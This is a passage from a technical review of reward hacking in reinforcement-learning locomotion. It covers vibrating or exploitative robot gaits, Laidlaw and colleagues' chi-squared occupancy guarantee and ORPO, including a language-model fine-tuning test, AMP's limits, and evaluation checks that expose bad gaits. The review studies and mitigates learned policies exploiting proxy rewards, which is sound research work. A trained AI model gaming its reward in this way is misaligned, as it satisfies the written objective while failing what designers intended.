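| Cloning first, fixed cloning term | 28.7% | 1.1 | 0 of 3 |
| Cloning first, adjustable cloning term | 18.9% | 1.5 | 3 of 3 |

The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone had a hand-written reward of 15 terms and completed every course in the training simulator, so its results there did not show how badly it would transfer. Three crossings of the slippery board are too few to rank the other methods, but the slope and speed results agree with the board results. Even the best method needed a penalty to stop the motors vibrating, this time on how sharply the policy's output changes with small changes in its sensor readings.

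Cloning can also leave a policy with too little variety in its actions for reinforcement learning to improve it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proposes training the policy on the range of actions the demonstrator could plausibly have taken, instead of fitting the recorded ones exactly. This made later reinforcement learning more effective, but the real-world tests involved handling objects, not walking.

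A cloned policy can drift back to an exploit because cloning changes where the search begins but the reward still ranks the gaits the same way. Whether it drifts depends mainly on whether a series of small changes, each raising the return, leads from the cloned gait to the exploit. Digit's feet, for example, could move inwards a few millimetres at a time, with the tracking reward improving slightly as they do. If the cloned gait is a local optimum, the policy tends to stay with it. Exploration noise and longer training give the policy more chances to find a path to the exploit.

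A cloning term limits the drift but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that moving an action a distance x from the expert's improves the PPO objective by g × x, while the cloning term subtracts w × x². The policy then settles at x = g/(2w), so halving the weight w doubles the drift, and fading the term out removes the limit. Later training can't change a frozen decoder, but the policy can still drift through the residual action or by using the decoder's commands in a different order.

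## What theory says about staying close to demonstrated behaviour

AMP, tracking rewards and cloning terms all keep a policy close to demonstrated behaviour. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, proves that staying close to known behaviour prevents reward hacking under certain conditions. The proof applies to reinforcement learning in general, but none of the paper's experiments involves a walking robot.

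### Hacking relative to a base policy

The theory starts from a base policy whose behaviour is already known, such as an existing robot controller or the policy that produced the demonstrations. Laidlaw and colleagues count a written reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising this proxy and ending up with a policy that gets less true reward than the base policy.

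In a short talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw suggests that the base policy can represent the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward. Someone who writes a velocity-tracking reward probably pictures a robot taking ordinary steps, and the steps that hold the commanded speed may well be the better ones. If the robot instead vibrates its legs, which the designer did not picture, a high tracking reward no longer goes with good movement.

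This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. It also excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If a designer accidentally reversed the sign of the true reward, the robot would do badly, but the reversed reward would not count as a proxy.

### The guarantee

A policy's occupancy measure, μ, records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

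μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × (1 if the robot is in state s and takes action a, otherwise 0)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so each is a share of the policy's time, with earlier steps counting for more. Weighting the rewards by these shares and adding them up gives the policy's return multiplied by 1 − γ. Two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure therefore earn nearly the same return under any reward of moderate size, including a true reward that nobody has written down.

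The theorem measures the distance between two occupancy measures by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum over all states and actions of (μ_policy − μ_base)² / μ_base

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let a policy's gain be its return minus the base policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

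Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy gains 0.8 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward could fall.

The proof rescales both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Call them Z for the true reward and Z′ for the proxy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is Z′ − rZ, which has a mean of 0 under the base policy and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving from the base policy to the new one changes the average of this unexplained part by

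sum of (μ_policy − μ_base) × (Z′ − rZ).

Dividing the first factor by √μ_base and multiplying the second by it leaves the sum unchanged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is then at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), where 1 − r² is the variance. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from rZ, and so from the true reward. Dividing by r gives the theorem.

A designer can't measure the true gain during training, but can maximise the right-hand side of the theorem, which amounts to maximising

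proxy return − λ × √χ², with λ = (standard deviation of the proxy) × √(1 − r²).

The base policy has a gain of 0 and a χ² of 0, so the best policy under this objective earns at least as much true reward as the base policy, but it may not earn more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

### Why the measure of distance matters

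When companies train language models on human feedback, they usually penalise a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For occupancy measures, it is the sum of μ_policy × ln(μ_policy/μ_base). Suppose an exploit takes up 1% of the new policy's time and 0.01% of the base policy's. Its KL term is 0.01 × ln(100), or about 0.046, while its chi-squared term is about 0.01²/0.0001 = 1.0.

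If the exploit were a hundred times rarer under the base policy, its chi-squared term would rise to about 100 and its KL term to only 0.092. Because the objective takes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the chi-squared penalty would grow tenfold, while the KL penalty would double. A designer can compensate by raising the weight on KL, but a weight high enough to counter very rare exploits also penalises harmless changes more heavily.

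The penalty used in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions, and a small change in those can greatly change where a policy spends its time. Suppose a robot in a good posture has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a bad one that it never leaves. With a discount of 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time in the bad posture. Raising the chance to 2% increases that share to 66%, even though the action probabilities change very little, with a KL divergence of about 0.004.

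Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The cloning term that Jung and colleagues used for Digit appears to be one of these penalties, because the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal, fixed width is proportional to the squared difference between the actions at their centres. Such a term can still work well on a particular robot, as it did on Digit.

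### Results on five tasks

To apply the theory, Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In each round, ORPO runs the current policy and the base policy, then trains a discriminator to identify which policy produced each state-action pair. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of μ_policy/μ_base, which ORPO uses to calculate a penalty for each step. PPO then trains the policy on the proxy reward minus this penalty.

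They tested it on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. For the first three tasks, they obtained the base policy by behavioural cloning, for instance from a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

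| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
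| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. Penalising differences in occupancy rather than in actions made a large difference in the insulin task, where giving slightly less insulin each time can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty clearly outperformed the KL penalty only in the tomato world.

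The fifth task was training a language model. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent there because the model gives a single response to each prompt. The chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 with KL and 16.37 for the base model. It was also more reliable. When another language model judged the responses, it preferred the chi-squared models to the base model about 52% to 54% of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12% of comparisons.

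These results use the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. In three of the four tasks in the table, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty was 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy. The theorem gives that weight only when the correlation is about 0.98.

A strong penalty didn't always protect the policy in practice either. In the insulin task, a penalty weight of one standard deviation, high enough for any correlation, gave a true reward of −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy. The guarantee covers a policy whose bound is zero or positive, but training may not find one. ORPO also estimates the divergence with a neural network and clips extreme penalties to keep training stable.

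### Does the guarantee cover AMP?

AMP resembles ORPO in using a discriminator's scores as part of the reward, and Escontrela and colleagues link its least-squares loss to the Pearson chi-squared divergence. It would be easy to conclude that the theorem covers AMP, but the formulas suggest otherwise. (The comparison that follows is an inference from them, since none of these papers makes it.)

*Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) proves the chi-squared result for particular target scores. Let b be the discriminator's target for real data, a its target for generated data, and c the score the generator tries to reach. The proof requires b − a = 2 and b − c = 1. A longer version, *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), keeps the same conditions. AMP uses b = 1 and a = −1, so the proof would require c = 0, but AMP's style reward is highest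 at a score of 1.

Even with the right targets, the loss minimises a different chi-squared divergence from the one in the theorem. A movement that makes up a share p of the demonstrations and q of the policy's motion adds (p − q)²/(p + q) to the loss's divergence, but (p − q)²/p to the theorem's. The exploit that takes up 1% of the policy's time and 0.01% of the base policy's adds about 0.0097 to the loss's divergence and 0.98 to the theorem's. If the exploit were even rarer in the demonstrations, its contribution to the theorem's divergence could grow without limit, but its contribution to the loss's could not exceed 0.01.

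AMP's clipped style reward is similarly limited. With the A1's reward weights and an ideal discriminator, a movement that never appears in the data earns the policy at most about 0.49 less per step than perfect imitation. That difference was more than enough to suppress the A1's vibration, but a task reward without an upper limit, such as one for raw forward speed, could outweigh it.

The data also don't meet the theorem's requirements. ORPO can run its base policy as often as necessary, but the A1's discriminator had only a few seconds of a dog's motion to learn from, with no actions recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the theorem also holds with states alone, but only if both rewards depend only on states. Whether a gait is usable also depends on motor torque.

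### What a guarantee requires

A guarantee relative to the base policy is useful only if that policy already performs the intended task acceptably. Under this definition, a new policy that drags a foot just as badly as the demonstrator hasn't hacked the reward. A policy that satisfies the bound will be close to the best possible if the demonstrator is.

The proxy must also correlate with the true reward within the demonstrator's behaviour. A designer could estimate this by running the base policy on the real robot and recording motor heat and impact forces alongside the tracking reward. If the strides that track speed best also land hardest, the correlation could be negative, and the theorem would not apply.

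The demonstrations have to cover the situations the robot will meet. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information. Flat-ground data therefore can't support a guarantee about climbing stairs.

Finally, the penalty must be strong enough. In the traffic task, the base policy scored −2.28 thousand, and different weights on the chi-squared penalty gave these results:

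| Penalty weight | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35, with wide variation between runs |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

A quarter of the best weight gave almost no protection. Five times the best weight was safe but lost more than half of the improvement over the base policy.

### The cost of staying close

The penalty increases with a behaviour's distance from the demonstrations, so it also discourages a better gait that differs from them. Suppose the demonstrated gait earns a proxy reward of 1.30 per step, a better gait earns 1.38 and an exploit earns 1.42, and their distances from the demonstrations, measured as √χ², are 0, 2 and 4. The better gait scores higher than the exploit only if the penalty's weight is above 0.04/2 = 0.02, and higher than the demonstrated gait only if the weight is below 0.08/2 = 0.04. If the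 better gait were at a distance of 3.5, the weight would have to be both above 0.08 and below 0.023, so no weight would make the better gait score highest.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a workable penalty weight exists. In four small grid worlds, they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and one that optimised the true reward. They then looked for any weight that would rank the third policy above the other two. They tried chi-squared and KL penalties, and two ways of converting what each agent had learned into a policy, which made 16 combinations across the four worlds, with ten seeds each. No seed had a workable weight in nine of the combinations, and all ten seeds had one in only two.

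One of the grid worlds was a version of the tomato task. At most 30% of seeds had a workable weight there, yet ORPO had improved greatly on its base policy in a similar task. The base policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy that was trained on the true reward and then made to act randomly 10% of the time, so it was already close to the best behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained in a version of the task without the exploit. They also compared only three fixed policies, so their test doesn't rule out a weight that would allow a smaller improvement.

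Their own method doesn't require the policy to stay close to a safe one. When the agent has a new experience with an unexpected reward, the software trains one copy of the agent with it and one without. It scores both copies using what the agent has already learned about rewards, which began with data free of hacking, and discards the experience if training on it lowers the score. They tested this on Ant, a simulated legged robot, after adding a false bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving forward. The robot performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Across the continuous-control tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

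Opryshko and colleagues note as a limitation that the method can't reject an exploit that the agent's learned reward already favours. A vibrating gait earns its reward through ordinary velocity tracking, without any false bonus, so the method probably wouldn't reject it.

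## Tests that expose a bad gait, and how the remedies compare

None of the methods described so far guarantees a usable gait, so someone still has to test each policy before it runs on a real robot. The return is a poor test because training has already maximised it. More useful measurements are ones that the reward leaves out or weights only lightly:

| Measurement | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
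| Cost of transport | Energy wasted on shaking |
| Peak torque and peak joint speed | Movements the motors can't produce |
| Action rate, the change in the policy's output from one step to the next | Jittery commands |
| Peak force under each foot | Landings that could break a gearbox |
| Timing of each foot's contact with the ground | Shuffling, hopping or a foot that never lifts |
| Time each joint spends at its limit | A joint that presses against its stop |

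The vibrating A1 would fail on cost of transport alone, with values between 5 and 14 when both usable gaits stayed below 2.

These measurements are needed because gaits that look alike on video can perform differently. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, a 2026 paper, compared policies on a real humanoid. Two policies trained with AMP were hard to tell apart by eye, but one had a 16.3% lower cost of transport when walking forwards.

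Averaging several measurements into one score can also hide a fault. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, score a policy from 0 to 1 on each of eight measures, including motor power, joint limits and torque smoothness. They combine the scores with a weighted geometric mean. If seven equally weighted scores are 0.95 and the eighth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.84 but the geometric mean is 0.72. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is also zero.

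### From the training simulator to hardware

*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source workflow used on the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids. The checks start before training, when the designer moves each joint with an on-screen slider to catch reversed axes, checks that every reward term responds as expected, and confirms that the robot stands when the policy's output is zero.

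Tests of a trained policy use both scripted commands, such as a sweep through different speeds, and random ones. Scripted commands make small differences between policies easier to detect. In a 50-second scripted test, one G1 policy had an average forward speed error of 0.070 metres per second. With random commands, its error averaged 0.142 over ten 50-second runs, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so a difference of 0.01 between two runs could easily be chance. The standard deviation fell to 0.003 when each run lasted 500 seconds. Random commands are also useful because they cover situations that nobody thought to script.

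The software also reports each joint's acceleration, limit violations and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk is especially sensitive to vibration. For example, one joint might swing 0.3 radians either side of its average position twice a second, while another shakes by 0.1 radians ten times a second. The shaking joint moves a third as far in each swing, but its peak acceleration is about 8 times as high and its peak jerk about 42 times as high.

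The same tests then run in MuJoCo, which simulates contact differently from the training simulator. Zhao and colleagues found that policies that consistently exceeded joint limits in the training simulator reliably failed to transfer to MuJoCo, so joint-limit violations are an early warning that is easy to check.

A policy can also complete a task on hardware and still have a fault. Zhao and colleagues trained two policies to perform the same dance, one with a penalty on how much the output changes between neighbouring sensor readings. Both policies danced on the real G1, but without the penalty the motors vibrated audibly. In MuJoCo tests, the policy without the penalty also had higher jerk and more movement above 10 cycles a second.

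They also advise designers to compare the reward with separate measures of task performance, because a reward that rises while performance stays flat suggests reward hacking. That comparison would miss the A1's vibration, because the robot tracked the commanded speed very well while vibrating. Their hardware results are qualitative, since they had no motion-capture system to measure the robots' movement.

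### How much a second simulator reveals

A second simulator can expose a policy that works only in the first. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained ANYmal policies in neural-network simulators learned from recordings of walking. In some of these simulators, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. In a physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples from which to learn when a robot would fall.

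But a sound gait can fail in the second simulator because the two simulators model the robot differently. *SKooP* (2026) notes that its training simulator sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, and that this setting causes failure in MuJoCo. A designer therefore has to check that both simulators describe the same robot before blaming the gait. *Booster Lab* (2026) adds a third check in another simulator, Webots, using the robot model and software interface intended for the real machine.

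Wu and colleagues tested whether MuJoCo results predict performance on a real robot. They chose a policy that had done well in training but poorly on a Unitree Go2, and measured the robot's movement with 12 motion-capture cameras. MuJoCo's estimates of speed tracking were about 37% closer to the real measurements than the training simulator's. Its errors were about a third as large as the training simulator's for joint limits and motor power, and for stability and smoothness.

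They also scored four policies in MuJoCo and ran them on the Go2:

| Policy | MuJoCo score | Sideways pulls survived | Stairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 |

The policies rank in the same order on the MuJoCo test as on the pulls, and in nearly the same order as on the stairs. Four policies are a small sample, though, and the researchers designed both the test and the policy that came first. The Go2's built-in learned controller also completed all 85 stairs but survived only 5 of the 20 pulls, so success in one hardware trial is weak evidence of how a robot will do in a different one.

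Some quantities that are easy to read in simulation are hard to measure on a robot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) could not calculate the reward on its robot because the sensors don't provide the necessary body velocity and contact information. It instead ran the robot at constant commanded speeds and measured its performance by hand. Vibration is easier to record, and *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) does so with motion sensors on a G1's torso, head and wrist.

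### When the test itself is wrong

Bora's simulated humanoid passed several tests that should have caught its faults. He was training it to lift one leg, using a curriculum that required a higher lift each time the average joint error fell below 0.25 radians. The required height increased seven times, about as quickly as the rules allowed, but the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees).

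The average hid this error because it covered ten joints and the whole motion. If one of J joints misses by e radians for a fraction ρ of the motion, it adds

ρ × e / J

to the average. With ten joints and a miss that lasts 30% of the motion, the hip adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 radians. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07, well below the threshold. If the other joints were perfect, the hip would have to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, before the check rejected the motion. Checking for falls didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

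Bora's correction is to check the largest error among the joints that the motion moves, and to check the result directly. The raised foot must reach a minimum height and carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the lift. The designer should also play the reference motion without a policy to confirm that the requirement is achievable. One of Bora's checks required the foot to stay in the air for 50% of the lift, but at half height the reference motion kept it there for only about 30%. It also helps to log how often the check blocks advancement, since a check that never does so provides no evidence of skill.

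**Exploration noise.** During training, the same robot's foot appeared to reach 61% to 69% of its target height, but with the noise off, it didn't lift at all. Noise in the ankle's commands had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while it still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Bora therefore measures the policy without exploration noise and counts height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton.

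**Synchronised resets.** Bora also tested how well the robot withstood pushes. He reset all the simulated robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so every push came at nearly the same point in the stride. Pushes from one side made 88% of the robots fall at 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% at 2.0 metres per second. Simulating more robots would only have made the fall rate at that point more precise.

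The correction is to push each robot at a different random time, within a window at least as long as one stride. If a stride takes 0.8 seconds and the window lasts 1 second, a quarter of the stride still receives twice as many pushes as the rest. A 1.6-second window covers every part equally. With random timing over 1 second, Bora's results became plausible:

| Size of push (m/s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
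|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Fell while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

These figures combine pushes from four directions. An earlier version of the test reported the largest push that caused no falls from at least one direction, which hid a 38% fall rate from another. A claim that the robot survives pushes from every direction has to use the result from the worst direction.

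Bora's fall rates may not apply to other robots, but the errors in the tests mainly involve arithmetic and timing and could affect any robot.

### Scoring forces instead of postures

Reliable tests can also help designers choose between remedies. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* says that researchers often choose between tracking rewards and discriminators based on precedent or anecdotal success. A few studies compare such methods directly.

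AMP's usual inputs leave out the forces under the feet. *ADP* (Adversarial Dynamics Priors; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps AMP's loss and style reward but changes the discriminator's inputs. The discriminator scores sequences of eight control steps using the speed of the robot's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the force under each foot, whether each foot touches the ground, the commanded velocity and the tracking error, but no joint angles.

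The demonstrations come from trajectory optimisation on a simplified robot with a single rigid body and two feet. Lee and colleagues trained the AMP baseline on the same trajectories, converted into joint angles, so the two methods differed mainly in their inputs. A third method used a fixed formula instead of a discriminator to reward similarity to the same forces and momentum.

They tested all the methods on a simulated G1 by suddenly changing its velocity by 3 metres per second in each of four directions:

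| Training method | Stayed up | Recovery time (s) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.52 | 2.89 |
| Fixed dynamics reward | 14.1% | 9.73 | 2.68 |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 | 1.30 |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 | 0.84 |

Robots that fell received fixed penalty values for recovery time and speed error, so those columns partly reflect the fall rate. Lee and colleagues also report the strongest push at which at least 80% of robots stay up, which is 99 newton-seconds for AMP and 115.5 for ADP. These values are one step apart in their series of tests. The AMP value is also inconsistent with the table, where only 73.4% of AMP robots stayed up after a push of 3 metres per second, which is equal to 99 newton-seconds.

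ADP depends heavily on its settings. Its success rate fell to 49.2% when sequences were 4 control steps long instead of 8, and to 33.6% when they were 16, both well below AMP's rate. Removing the foot-contact signal reduced it to 30.5%, while removing the foot forces reduced it only to 82.0%. The researchers tuned the reward weights of both methods for recovery from pushes but report no similar search over AMP's inputs.

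The ADP paper compares ADP with AMP on the real G1 using videos of people pushing the robot by hand, and reports no success rates for these tests. It doesn't compare ADP with AMP trained on good motion capture, which may be a stronger baseline. It also acknowledges that ADP doesn't explicitly encourage natural joint movement. The results support adding forces and contacts to the discriminator when a robot has to withstand pushes, but they provide no evidence about energy use or motor wear.

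### Natural movement without following a clip

A tracking reward can hinder recovery from a push by holding the robot to the clip's pose, a problem that *Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia et al., 2026) addresses.

They trained a network on human walking adapted to the G1, which took about an hour. The network predicts the angles of 17 upper-body joints and eight gait features, such as step length and width, from the commanded velocity and the last half-second of hip, knee and foot movement. PPO then trains the policy with an ordinary locomotion reward plus a reward for matching these predictions. Because the predictions depend on what the robot's legs are doing, the robot doesn't have to keep pace with a fixed clip. The matching reward starts at zero and increases only after the robot can balance and recover. The finished policy runs without the prediction network.

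The researchers compared this method with the locomotion reward alone and with tracking policies, each trained on a single clip. To score style, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two motions in time to align them before measuring their difference. The combined results from simulation were as follows:

| Training method | Upper-body style error | Fell after a disturbance | Recovery time (s) |
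|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion reward only | 2.41 | 4.1% | about 0.9 |
| Predictive style matching | 0.31 | 4.4% | about 0.9 |
| Tracking a clip | Lowest | 21.5% | 1.80 |

Predictive style matching made the upper body move much more naturally with almost no loss of stability. Tracking did worst under sideways pushes, when the robot's recovery poses differed most from the clip. These figures come from simulation. All three policies also ran on the real G1, but the researchers describe those results without giving success rates.

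The style score measures resemblance to human walking, not fitness for hardware. The locomotion reward already included penalties for foot slip, impacts, joint limits and jerky commands, and the policy trained on it alone was stable. The experiment therefore shows how to improve the appearance of a gait that was already usable. Nedelchev and colleagues didn't compare their method with AMP or with a more general tracking system such as ZEST.

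### A simpler walker as the teacher

Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, used no human motion. They first trained a policy for a simple two-dimensional walker, a central mass on two springy legs with motors at the hips, and recorded its body height and the positions of both feet as it moved. A discriminator then rewarded a full humanoid for moving its body and feet in a similar way, and this reward had the same weight as the reward for speed. The simple walker's movements still serve as demonstrations, although no person or animal performed them.

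The only baseline was the same humanoid trained on the speed reward alone. At 4 metres per second, the new method reduced the average squared difference from the simple walker by 44.4%. This is weak evidence about gait quality, because the test measured how closely the humanoid matched the walker, and only the new method rewarded the humanoid for copying it.

The improvement was also uneven. The error in foot height fell by 62.2% for the right foot but only 2.4% for the left, which casts some doubt on the claim that the gait became more symmetrical. Liu and Lau tested the method only in simulation, on a humanoid that couldn't move sideways or turn. They don't report energy use or impact forces, so it's unclear whether the gait would work on a real robot.

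### Why the results are hard to combine

The same kind of baseline can perform very differently in two studies. Without motion data, the simulated G1 fell in 94.5% of trials in Lee and colleagues' study, but in only 4.1% in Nedelchev and colleagues' study. The studies used different pushes and reward terms, so we can't use these figures to compare ADP with predictive style matching. Comparisons across different robots are even less reliable.

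Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Zhao and colleagues found that the default set-up of BeyondMimic, a tracking method, failed on their dance data even in simulation, until they added more randomisation and a smoothness penalty. Nedelchev and colleagues used a version of BeyondMimic as their tracking baseline, and different settings might have reduced its falls. The reference motion also affects results. In *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), policies followed human running more accurately when researchers had first adjusted the motion to the robot's dynamics instead of only its joint angles. *APEX* (2025) describes tracking as laborious to tune and AMP as unstable, but it proposes an alternative to both.

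Many studies also use few training runs. Zhao and colleagues recommend at least five seeds before drawing conclusions. Wu and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and kept the run with the best MuJoCo score, which shows what a method can achieve but not how reliably.

Hardware evidence is probably biased towards success. A video of a robot recovering from a push doesn't show how many attempts came before it, and researchers have little incentive to publish a policy that broke a robot. Counts of successes and failures, such as those from Wu and colleagues and from the Digit experiments, are therefore more informative than a video.

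The following table compares how the remedies deal with the three main causes of unusable gaits: a reward that favours the wrong gait, a search that misses a better one, and errors in the simulator. The figures for training effort come from different robots and tasks, so they indicate only a rough scale.

| Remedy | Data, tuning and training | Wrong optimum | Poor exploration | Simulator exploits | What remains |
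|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written penalties | No data; weights for each robot; 147 million steps for ANYmal | Works if a large enough term covers the fault | Can help, but strong penalties encourage standing still | Stops those that a term covers, such as hard landings | Faults nobody foresaw |
| Limits and terminations | No data; thresholds to choose; about 29 hours per run for the skateboarding K1 | Works for faults the simulator can measure | Can guide the search or block it | Stops those that break a limit | Brief overloads hidden by an average; badly chosen thresholds |
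| Tracking a reference motion | A feasible clip per skill; tracking weights; about 10 hours per skill in ZEST | Works for the motion it scores | Helps, especially when episodes start within the clip | Partial; Solo8 still landed hard | Poor recovery away from the clip; wrong foot contacts |
| AMP | Seconds to minutes of motion; a balance between task and style; 4 billion steps for the A1 | Works if style has enough weight | Helps when episodes start from demonstrated poses | Stops those visible in the discriminator's inputs | Mode collapse; excessive forces and torques, unless the inputs include them |
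| Latent action prior | Recorded commands, as few as 92 transitions for the A1; a residual weight; about an hour for the Go2 | Usually needs an imitation reward as well | Helps from the first random actions | Little protection on its own | Good postures in the wrong order; vibrating torques |
| Cloning before reinforcement learning | A controller to copy; a cloning weight; two stages of training | Limited unless a cloning term stays in the loss | Starts the search near a working gait | Partial, if the policy stays near that gait | Drift towards the exploit; the expert's mistakes |
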